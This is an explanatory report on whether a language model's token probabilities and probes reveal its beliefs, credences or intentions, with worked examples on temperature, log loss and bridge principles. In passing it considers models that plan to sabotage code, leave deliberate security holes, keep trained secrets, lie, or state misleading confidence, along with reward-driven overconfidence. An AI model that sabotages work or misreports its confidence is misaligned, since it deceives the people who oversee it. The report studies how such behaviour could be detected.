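# Is a language model's next-token distribution good evidence of what it believes or intends?

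## What a next-token distribution is and what it would be evidence of

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The model writes by drawing one token from the list, adding it to the text and computing a new list. Because the list includes tokens the model did not write, people often read it as a sign of how sure the model is, what it knows, what it is about to do or what it is holding back. Researchers disagree about whether it is good evidence of any of these.

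Suppose someone asks a model "Is Sting a police officer?" (Sting is a musician who used to sing in a band called The Police.) The model assigns 67 percent probability to "No", 24 percent to "Yes" and 9 percent to "He", and it answers "No". An observer may take the 24 percent for doubt. It could also be an estimate of how often "Yes" follows such a question in the training text, jokes and mistakes included. Or the network may represent a definite answer internally, with the 24 percent left over from a crude association between Sting and the word "police". The choice between these readings matters more if the question is whether the model plans to sabotage the program it is writing, and it again answers "No" with 24 percent on "Yes".

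The numbers are invented, but the question comes from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), where the split was reversed. In that example, the model put high probability on the wrong answer, "yes", while a small classifier that took the network's internal numbers as input picked "no".

### From hidden state to probabilities

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the route from text to probabilities. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of blocks then revises these vectors, each block working on the output of the one before, so that the vector at each position comes to reflect the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. Call the last one, at the final layer and the final position, h. A matrix W, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each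 token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by h gives each token a score, its logit:

logits = W h

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For token k with logit x_k,

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. In the Sting case, let the logits be 2 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "He", and ignore every other token. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the 67, 24 and 9 percent above. Other temperatures give other distributions from the same logits:

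| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "He" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 |

As the temperature T falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1; as T grows, the distribution flattens towards equal shares. So "the model gives 'Yes' 24 percent" is incomplete without a temperature. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the value used in training, typically 1. The logit margin, the difference between the logits of two answer tokens, does not depend on temperature. Between "No" and "Yes" it is 1 at every temperature, while the odds between the two answers are exp(margin / T), about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5.

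The last column of the table holds the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

For the distribution at temperature 1, the three terms of the entropy are 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31, which sum to about 1.2 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and three equally likely tokens have 1.58. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of tokens, regardless of their meaning. "He" could begin "He is" or "He isn't", so its 9 percent can't be assigned to either answer, but it still adds to the entropy. On two of their three datasets, Liu and colleagues dealt with such leftover probability by rescaling the probabilities of "true" and "false" to sum to 1. Doing the same here would change 67 and 24 percent to 73 and 27.

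Someone who sees only the model's answers also needs to know whether the system samples from the full distribution, since many do not. Under top-p sampling, the system draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. If p is 0.6, that set contains only "No", so asking the question a hundred times would produce "No" every time, even though the distribution gives "Yes" a probability of nearly a quarter. The frequencies of one-token answers converge to the model's own probabilities only when temperature and p are both 1.

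### Longer answers, and two stages of training

Most answers take more than one token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. For a two-token answer (a, b) to a prompt s,

p(a, b | s) = p(a | s) × p(b | s, a)

If "David" has a probability of 0.9 after the question "Who directed *Fight Club*?", and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", the full name has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. These products shrink quickly as the sequence gets longer. In Keeling and Street's example, a sequence of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.000014, or one in 70,000, even though every word was likely. Software therefore works with logarithms of probabilities, usually called "logprobs".

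Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the distribution at the answer is conditional on that reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that Sting is a musician, not a policeman, "No" will have almost all the probability, whatever its probability was before the reasoning. The probability of "No" given the question alone is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, weighted by how likely each piece was, and no single next-token distribution contains it.

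What a model's probabilities estimate depends on how it was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text. During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If texts of a certain kind continue with "Yes" one time in four, the distribution that fits them best gives "Yes" a probability of one quarter. A base model's 24 percent for "Yes" is therefore primarily an estimate of how often such texts continue that way.

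Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. Reward raises the probability of whatever tokens led to a high score, regardless of how common they are in any body of text. If the scoring favours firm answers, "Yes" can fall from 24 percent to 1 percent while the model learns nothing new about Sting. After post-training, the distribution is better described as tendencies to act, so an interpretation that suits a base model may be wrong for the assistant made from it.

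### Probes

Liu and colleagues use the term "querying" for ranking possible answers by the probabilities the model gives them. The alternative is probing, in which a researcher feeds the model many pairs of a question and a proposed answer, records the hidden state for each pair, and labels each pair correct or incorrect. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. The probe is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct.

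Querying and probing are similar. The margin between "No" and "Yes" is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights fixed by two rows of W. A linear probe is also a weighted sum, but its weights are learned from examples labelled true or false. The two can disagree even when both read the final layer, as they did in *Cognitive Dissonance*. The hidden states there were not quite the same, however, because the probe used the state after the proposed answer and the query used the state before it.

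Liu and colleagues note that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe detects, and that an unsuccessful one does not establish that the model lacks or ignores that information. The probe also learns from many labelled examples, while the model has to answer without any. Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021 and are very small by present standards. Results on such models are evidence about how outputs can relate to internal states, but not about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

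### Belief, credence and intention

In this report, a belief is a state that tracks whether something is true and guides behaviour. This working definition is loose enough to apply to a machine and strict enough to test. A state can meet one condition without the other. To track the truth about Sting's profession, and about professions generally, the state must differ between true and false statements and change when the evidence in the prompt changes. To guide behaviour, it must affect what the model does in more than one kind of task. A model that believes Sting is not a police officer should answer "No" when asked whether he is one, leave him off a list of police officers, and correct a user who asks which force he served in.

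A probe that separates true statements from false ones bears only on the first half. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict truth better than chance by picking up something like desires, if the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences, but researchers attribute them freely, and Keeling and Street sort the methods into three groups. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and use its answer, such as "75%", as the estimate. They can ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers; if 95 name Fincher, the estimate is 95%. Or they can ask the model to mark the statement "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" true or false and use the probability of the token "True". The three numbers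 need not agree. The first is also sampled text, so it might be "75%" on one run and "90%" on the next.

An intention, in the sense used here, is a state that persists and steers later outputs. If a model intentionally leaves a security hole in a program, then something in its internal states or its text pointed towards the hole before the model wrote the faulty line, persisted while it wrote other things, and shaped that line. A model with no such state might write the same line by mistake. A next-token distribution covers one step, so it can show that a faulty token, or a "Yes" after a question about plans, is likely at that step. Showing that a state persisted requires observing the model at two or more moments, and showing that it steered the output requires some way of telling what would have happened without it.

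### What makes evidence good

The distribution directly gives the probability of each possible next token. At temperature 1, with no tokens cut off, 24 percent on "Yes" means that a fresh draw has a 24 percent chance of producing "Yes". Beliefs and intentions have to be inferred. The standard measure of how strongly an observation supports or counts against a hypothesis is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

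Suppose a model answers "No" but puts at least 20 percent on "Yes", and we want to know whether it has an internal state that represents the answer as yes. If 60 percent of models with such a state put that much on "Yes", and 20 percent of models without one do, the observation is three times as likely when the state is present. This likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability that the model has the state from 10 percent to 25 percent, because odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence. If awkward wording led 60 percent of both kinds of model to put at least 20 percent on "Yes", the ratio would be 1, and the same observation would not be evidence either way.

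In both cases, the model's 24 percent is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Researchers also cannot calculate the ratio from the distribution alone. They need cases in which the right answer is known by other means, such as models deliberately trained to keep a secret and similar models that have none. A ratio measured on one model and one style of question may not hold for another. The same distribution can have a high ratio for one hypothesis and a ratio near 1 for another, so a distribution that is good evidence of a model's confidence may be poor evidence of its intentions.

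### Who can see the distribution

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run it at any temperature and read the hidden states and every logit at every position. Anyone can therefore both query and probe an open-weight model. An outsider using a commercial interface gets a small part of the distribution or none, and no hidden states.

OpenAI has long shown users only part of the distribution. According to a pre-GPT-6 version of *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, users can see at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. For any other token, the interface returns −9999.0, a placeholder for "very unlikely", so users can't see the tail of the distribution, the many tokens with very low probability. The company's strongest models since then offer less. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither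 log probabilities nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't mention either feature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. Three lighter models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have it, which implies that they can still return log probabilities with reasoning switched off.

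Google later added log probabilities for the Gemini models to its cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Its newer Interactions API omits them. When a user called LossFunctionary asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a reply said the omission was intended. From July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore custom temperatures, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

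According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, developers who call Claude models through OpenAI's software can't get log probabilities, because the system ignores the request and leaves the field empty. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, the system caps higher values at 1, and top-p has to stay at 0.99. Answer frequencies at these settings nearly match the model's probabilities, so an outsider can estimate the larger ones by asking the same question many times. With a hundred repetitions, an estimate of the 24 percent on "Yes" would typically be off by about 4 points. If the model reasons first, the frequencies describe its answers after reasoning. Repetition can't measure the smallest probabilities, because with top-p at 0.99, a model that put 99.5 percent on "No" would answer "No" every time.

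## The view that token probabilities are the most direct measure of what a model knows

People who hold this view point out that a model's sampled words, finished answers and stated confidence are all derived from its token probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) call the probability of a token given its context the fundamental unit of the model's computation. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) go further and claim that the distribution before sampling reflects the model's "exact" beliefs.

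### Why log loss favours an accurate estimate

A base model learns by lowering its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0.105 nats if that probability was 0.9, and 2.303 nats if it was 0.1.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss should report her real estimate. Suppose "Yes" follows a certain kind of text with frequency p, "No" follows the rest of the time, and the forecaster reports a probability q for "Yes". Her average loss is

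L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is always positive, so that point is the minimum.

If the true frequency of "Yes" is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average log loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765, because it reduces the loss a little when the answer is "Yes" but increases it by more when it isn't. Reporting 0.5 is also worse than reporting 0.7, with an average loss of 0.693. Accuracy alone would not distinguish reports of 0.7 and 0.9, because both count as guessing "Yes", which is right 70 percent of the time.

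The result also holds for a whole vocabulary. The average loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions match. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 nats and the penalty for reporting 0.9 is 0.154 nats.

Training moves a network's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data, though the network doesn't choose what to report. In the two-token case, the slope of the average loss with respect to the logit margin (the "Yes" logit minus the other token's) is q − p, where q is the model's probability for "Yes" and p is its frequency. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.7, the slope is 0.2, and training lowers the margin until q matches p. Log loss also shapes the model's use of phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", but only according to how often people write them in that context. Defenders of this view therefore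 trust the probability over the phrase. Calibration tests, discussed later, check how far that trust is justified when the text is an answer to a question.

### Reading the probabilities or asking the model

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion, including mistakes. Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction applies to language models, competence corresponds to the probabilities a model gives to strings of words, and performance to its responses to prompts. A model might give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" but still do badly when asked which word should come next, because answering also requires it to understand the question and apply what it has learned to a quoted sentence.

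Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six older models: three Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. In four tasks, the models had to predict the last word of a sentence (606 items), choose the more plausible of two last words (395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge single sentences as good or bad English, and pick the better of two sentences. The last two tasks used the same 735 pairs of sentences, which differed in one point of grammar. For each task, Hu and Levy read the probabilities of the words or sentences directly and also tried three ways of asking the model.

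Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words better when instructed to. Another was a preliminary test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 picked the better sentence about 80 percent of the time when asked and 60 percent by direct reading. Direct reading and prompting agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar.

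Both methods in this experiment read next-token probabilities. Asking the model meant comparing the probability of "Yes" with that of "No", or "1" with "2", after a question. The experiment therefore compared two distributions from the same model, and they gave different results. Anyone who claims that a model's next-token distribution measures its knowledge has to specify which distribution they mean. The probability of the sentence itself is a natural choice for grammar, but for Sting's profession it is less clear whether to use the probability of "No" after the question or that of "Sting is a musician" as a statement.

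Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities in particular. They computed a direct preference and a prompted preference for each pair of sentences, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The direct preference is the difference between the sentences' log probabilities. The prompted preference is the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers to a question about the sentences. When the question showed both sentences, they averaged this difference over both orders.

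If a model can introspect, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-twin, such as the same architecture trained from a different random start. On 294 pairs where the models did not nearly all agree, a near-twin's probabilities fitted a model's answers about as well as its own did, and the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Agreement between the two methods, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was around 0.25. A second experiment on choosing the next word, with 4,000 items from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random words, also found no sign of introspection.

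Binder and colleagues had reported a more favourable result in *Looking Inward* (2024). After fine-tuning, their models predicted their own hypothetical answers better than other models trained on the same facts about those answers. But for some properties, mostly of longer responses, their models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint would sway them. Song and colleagues point out that Binder's group trained the models for the task and did not control for how similar the compared models were. Both results are compatible with some self-knowledge, but neither shows that asking a model can safely replace reading its probabilities.

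One finding in the 2025 experiment is a problem for the view. Direct reading gave more correct judgments than asking in models below 70 billion parameters, but asking did better from 70 billion up. Part of the 2023 case for direct reading was that it revealed knowledge the answers missed, and that advantage is reversed in the larger models. Song and colleagues suggest that larger, newer models understand the questions better. That would explain why asking caught up, but not why it overtook a measure that is supposed to show the model's full competence.

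### What sampling throws away

The model computes the distribution before the system picks a token, and picking discards most of that information. A system that always picks the most likely token prints "No" whether the model gives that answer a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent. Someone with the logits can find the second most likely token and its probability after one forward pass, without repeated sampling.

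Mondal and colleagues used this to test how models handle chance. They told models that a die with six equally likely faces had just been cast, ended the text with "The die lands on face", and measured the probability of each number coming next. They call these probabilities the model's revealed belief. The model's stated answer was its choice in a multiple-choice question about the chance of a given face. They tested 12 open models from 2024 in more than 500 settings with dice, coins and arbitrary choices. Models that correctly chose 1/6 in the question still put far too much probability on face 1 when they completed the text. Models also favoured the first of several options described as equally likely. This bias also matters when researchers infer preferences from forced choices.

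A single completion would not have shown this lopsidedness, so the experiment supports the claim that distributions show more than samples do. It gives less support to calling those distributions beliefs. Revealed beliefs were often less accurate than stated answers, even on problems this simple. Mondal and colleagues infer that question-and-answer tests make the models look better than they are. But people who know that a die is fair also do badly when they try to make up random rolls, and their errors don't show that they think the die is loaded.

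### The test case of grammar

Grammar is a regularity of text itself, so if token probabilities measure any knowledge directly, they should measure knowledge of grammar. But linguists have long distinguished between whether a sentence is grammatical and how probable it is. When Noam Chomsky wrote "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in the 1950s, the sentence was grammatical but extremely improbable.

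Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the most careful defence of using probabilities anyway. They treat each sentence as the product of a message m and of whether the writer expressed it without error. If errors are rare, with probability ε, then for a correct sentence s and a version s′ with one error,

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

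A minimal pair is two sentences that carry the same message and differ in one point of grammar. Because the message is the same, the difference between their log probabilities measures the effect of the error. Probability is a poor guide to grammar when the messages differ. Suppose an error makes a sentence a thousand times less likely. If one message is a million times more common than another, the common message with an error is still more likely than the rare one without. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

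The experiments fit this account. GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80 percent of English minimal pairs. Hu and colleagues then pooled the sentences, ignoring the pairing, and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. It never rose above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing, even after they corrected for sentence length and word frequency.

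Critics think minimal pairs make the test too easy. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, changed the endings of sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water". In all eight models they tested, "cold laptops" lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical "water cold" did. "Cold tears", which is merely strange, lowered it about as much as the grammatical error in seven models and more in the eighth. The account by Hu and colleagues predicts such results, because "laptops" changes the message. Still, someone who sees only a low probability can't tell whether the sentence is ungrammatical or just odd, since the likelihood ratio for ungrammaticality over oddity is near 1 or below it.

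Two probing studies from 2026 examined whether hidden states separate properties that the probabilities combine. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of six base models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled, where the errors were much subtler. The table gives the range across the six models, including the 95 percent confidence limits.

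| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, pairing ignored (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The result reversed on pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where string probability beat the probe. The two scores correlated weakly to moderately, at 0.09 to 0.47. So the probe seems to measure something closer to grammar than overall likelihood is.

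Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a cruder probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe's weights are the difference between the average final-layer hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting probability, they fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned probability should then have failed on new sentences, but the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points. The logits are computed from that same layer, so information about grammar can be present at the last step without showing up clearly in the probabilities.

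Defenders can reasonably reply that probability sometimes does better than probing. On minimal pairs, Li and Kim found that probability beat their probe by up to 13.4 points in small models, while the probe's largest lead, in a larger model, was 6.9 points. They call the two measures complementary. In the study by Wang and colleagues, probability beat the probe on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested, and on English pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" it chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time. Neither study altered the hidden states to test whether the models use the signal the probes detect, which is a common limit of probing. A defender can therefore say that only the probabilities show the grammatical knowledge that reaches the output.

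These replies support only the narrower claim that, when sentences express the same message, differences in their probability are good evidence of what a model has learned about grammar. The probability of a single sentence is poor evidence of this, and a simple weighted sum of the hidden state is often better. The models studied are mostly small, but probabilities in larger models should still reflect both grammar and how common the message is, because a better model of text should be even more likely to give rare messages low probability.

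### The gap in the scoring-rule argument

The same problem limits the argument from log loss. In the derivation, p is how often a token follows a given text. If seven in ten documents that raise a question go on to repeat a popular mistake, a model minimizes its loss by giving the mistake a probability of 0.7, whether or not anything inside the network represents it as a mistake. Even if the model estimates the text accurately, we can infer a belief about the world only by also assuming that the text tends to be true.

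Even as an estimate of text, the distribution is guaranteed to be accurate only at the minimum loss, which real training does not reach. If a kind of context supplies one in a billion training tokens, giving a next token a probability of 0.9 there instead of the correct 0.7 raises the average loss by only 0.154 billionths of a nat. Training therefore does little to correct the error unless the same change also reduces the loss elsewhere.

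The guarantee also lapses when the loss changes. Suppose post-training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "Yes" is correct in 70 percent of the cases that the model can't tell apart. If it answers "Yes" with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward keeps rising past q = 0.7, from 0.58 there to 0.70 at q = 1, so it pushes the model towards always answering "Yes" unless another part of the training counteracts this.

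## The view that token probabilities describe text and not the model's beliefs

When asked whether Sting is a police officer, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 24 percent. On this view, that number describes text, such as how often people answer that kind of question with "Yes", and not the model's degree of belief. Supporters give three separate reasons: people often write false things and leave out true ones, probabilities are assigned to tokens while beliefs are about propositions, and a prediction of text averages over everyone who might be writing it.

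### One coin, three ideal answers

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend (2026) distinguish three tasks that a language model might perform when it completes a sentence about an event. The model might match how often each continuation occurs in text (distribution estimation), give the single best answer (response prediction), or match how often the event happens in the world.

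Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, while people who write about coin tosses write "heads" 80 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that models favour heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. An ideal model of text gives "heads" a probability of 0.8. A model that maximises accuracy outputs "heads" every time, because "tails" is always less likely to be correct. A model whose answers match the coin's frequencies outputs "heads" 60 percent of the time. If a model outputs "heads" with probability q, its expected accuracy is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

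| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" | Tosses called correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Match the text | 0.8 | 56% |
| Make the best guess | 1.0 | 60% |
| Match the coin | 0.6 | 52% |

The output that matches the coin has the lowest accuracy. An observer who sees only the probability of "heads" can't infer the coin's bias without knowing which task the model is performing, and changing the prompt can change the task. Questions with one right answer raise the same problem. Suppose two models have the same best guess for someone's date of birth, one with good evidence and the other with almost none. If both maximise accuracy, both give that date a probability near 1, so an observer can't tell from the distributions which model has good evidence.

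Outcomes appear in text as often as they happen in the world if writers see them and always report them, but people leave out the obvious. Paik and colleagues (2021), whom Wagner and Abend cite, found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow. When writers have to guess an outcome they haven't seen, the frequencies match only if they estimate the chances correctly and choose their answers at random in proportion to them. For a coin that lands tails 40% of the time, they would have to say "tails" four times in ten, even though they would be right more often if they always said "heads".

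Wagner and Abend use the distinction to reinterpret two earlier experiments. Hu and Levy expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities whether it continued "The keys to the cabinet" or answered a question about the next word. Wagner and Abend reply that a model continuing the text should give "are" a probability that matches how often it comes next, while a model answering the question should give it a probability near 1 if it is the most common continuation. They object similarly to Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers with a probe. Their account explains why answers can be more extreme than the evidence warrants, but not why some are wrong. Shifting probability towards the leading option doesn't change which option leads, yet in both experiments models gave some wrong answers where direct reading or the probe gave the right one.

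### Asking the model to state a probability

Wagner and Abend propose having the model write the probability into its answer, as in "60 percent heads". They call this second-order prediction, because the model predicts a distribution rather than an outcome. This removes the conflict between accuracy and honesty in the coin example. A model that estimates the chance of heads at 60 percent loses accuracy if it sometimes guesses "tails", but it can write "60 percent" without that loss. The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls second-order prediction the only theoretically sound method. The full text of May 2026 makes a weaker claim, allowing for a separately trained probability estimator as well.

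The proposal assumes that the model has an estimate, that the estimate is unbiased and that the model reports it. Wagner and Abend argue that reporting the estimate is the accurate thing to do, but whether training rewards this depends on how answers are scored. One toss can't show whether "60 percent" was right. If developers score stated probabilities over many tosses with a proper scoring rule such as log loss, the model scores best by reporting its real estimate. If they rely on raters who like firm answers, "95 percent" may score better. A model with a reason to mislead could also state any number.

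The stated number is also sampled text, so the proposal still relies on token probabilities and only changes which distribution an observer should use. Wagner and Abend concede that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They think better training can fix this, whereas removing the bias towards heads from token probabilities would require different data or a different loss.

### From tokens to propositions

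Even if everyone wrote only the truth, the probability a model gives the token "Yes" would not by itself be a credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street argue that inferring the credence from the probability requires a bridge principle, a rule that converts token probabilities into credences in propositions. They consider three such rules and reject them all.

Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other affirmations such as "sure" and "absolutely" 0.10 in total, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12, and unrelated tokens such as "triangle" the remaining 0.08. The simple bridge principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.60. But "absolutely" also affirms that Fincher directed the film, so the probability of one answer is split among several wordings. The additive bridge principle adds the probabilities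 of all the tokens that mean yes, which gives 0.70. Treating denials the same way gives a credence of 0.10 that Fincher didn't direct the film. The two credences add up to only 0.80 because "Probably" and the unrelated tokens account for the other 0.20.

The normalised bridge principle divides the probability of the affirmations by the combined probability of the affirmations and denials, which gives 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. It leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but it also leaves out "Probably", which does express one. If "Probably" counts as a full yes, the credence is 0.82 / 0.92 = 0.89. If it counts as half a yes and half a no, the credence is 0.76 / 0.92 = 0.83. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to choose, because the strength of the word and the probability of the token are different scales. They add that "Is it true that Fincher directed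 *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities from the original question, though it asks about the same proposition.

Temperature is another difficulty, because a model's credences, if it has any, should depend on its weights, but the user or provider chooses the temperature. In the Sting example, the credence that he is a police officer, normalised over "Yes" and "No", is 0.12 at temperature 0.5, 0.27 at temperature 1 and 0.38 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street prefer the training temperature, which is a good reply for a base model, since log loss compares the probabilities at that temperature with the text. The reply is less convincing after post-training, because reward changes the logits for reasons other than frequency. But the objection affects only the size of the credence, since no temperature makes "Yes" more probable than "No" if "Yes" has the lower logit.

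### An attempt to define credences anyway

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the normalised principle. They add up the probabilities of all the ways a model might assent after the question "Is it the case that p?", including longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). They do the same for dissent and call that total ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

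cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In the *Fight Club* example, this again gives 0.875. Hofweber and colleagues leave out "Probably" and similar hedges because they want to be able to ask whether a model's hedges match its credences, and they couldn't if the hedges helped to determine the credences. This answers the charge that the omission is arbitrary, but leaving out hedges can produce a credence that conflicts with the model's most likely answer. If a model gives "Unlikely" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04, its credence under the formula is 0.6, although it would answer "Unlikely" nine times out of ten. The definition also fixes one wording of the question, so Keeling and Street's point about equivalent questions still applies.

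The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in p and in not-p add up to 1, so we can test whether they do. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that if they don't, some other pair of credences is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Suppose the formula gives a model 0.8 for p and 0.4 for not-p. The total squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 if p is true and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 if p is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 do better either way, with errors of 0.18 and 0.98. A model that aims at truth should therefore avoid such incoherence, but a model that only predicts text has no reason to, because people contradict one another.

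Hofweber and colleagues don't think base models have beliefs, because a belief is defective whenever it is false, while a base model's internal state is defective only if it makes the text predictions worse. A false picture of the world may sometimes predict text better than a true one. Training for truthfulness could change this by selecting internal states partly for being true. They acknowledge that even this training doesn't select exactly for truth, because human raters reward what they think is true.

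Post-training may thus give a model beliefs while making their strength harder to infer from its output. In the earlier example, reward pushed a model towards always saying "Yes" when "Yes" was correct 70 percent of the time. If training reached that point, the formula would assign a credence of 1 to a model whose best estimate was 0.7. Hofweber and colleagues also limit their account to what they call "revealed belief", and say it will not work for models that have learned to lie. The formula therefore gives a usable measure of how a model answers a direct question, but it doesn't show whether the answer is sincere.

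### An average over possible authors

A base model continues a text without being told for certain who wrote it. Suppose the text asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is a popular myth, and the next word is the author's answer. The context leaves a probability of 0.7 that the author is an expert, who writes "yes" 5 percent of the time, and 0.3 that the author believes the myth and writes "yes" 90 percent of the time. The best prediction for "yes" is

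0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.035 + 0.270 = 0.305

Most of the 0.305 comes from the believer, and no part of this calculation is a 30.5 percent credence that the Wall is visible. The network might represent the answer as plainly no and use that fact to predict the expert.

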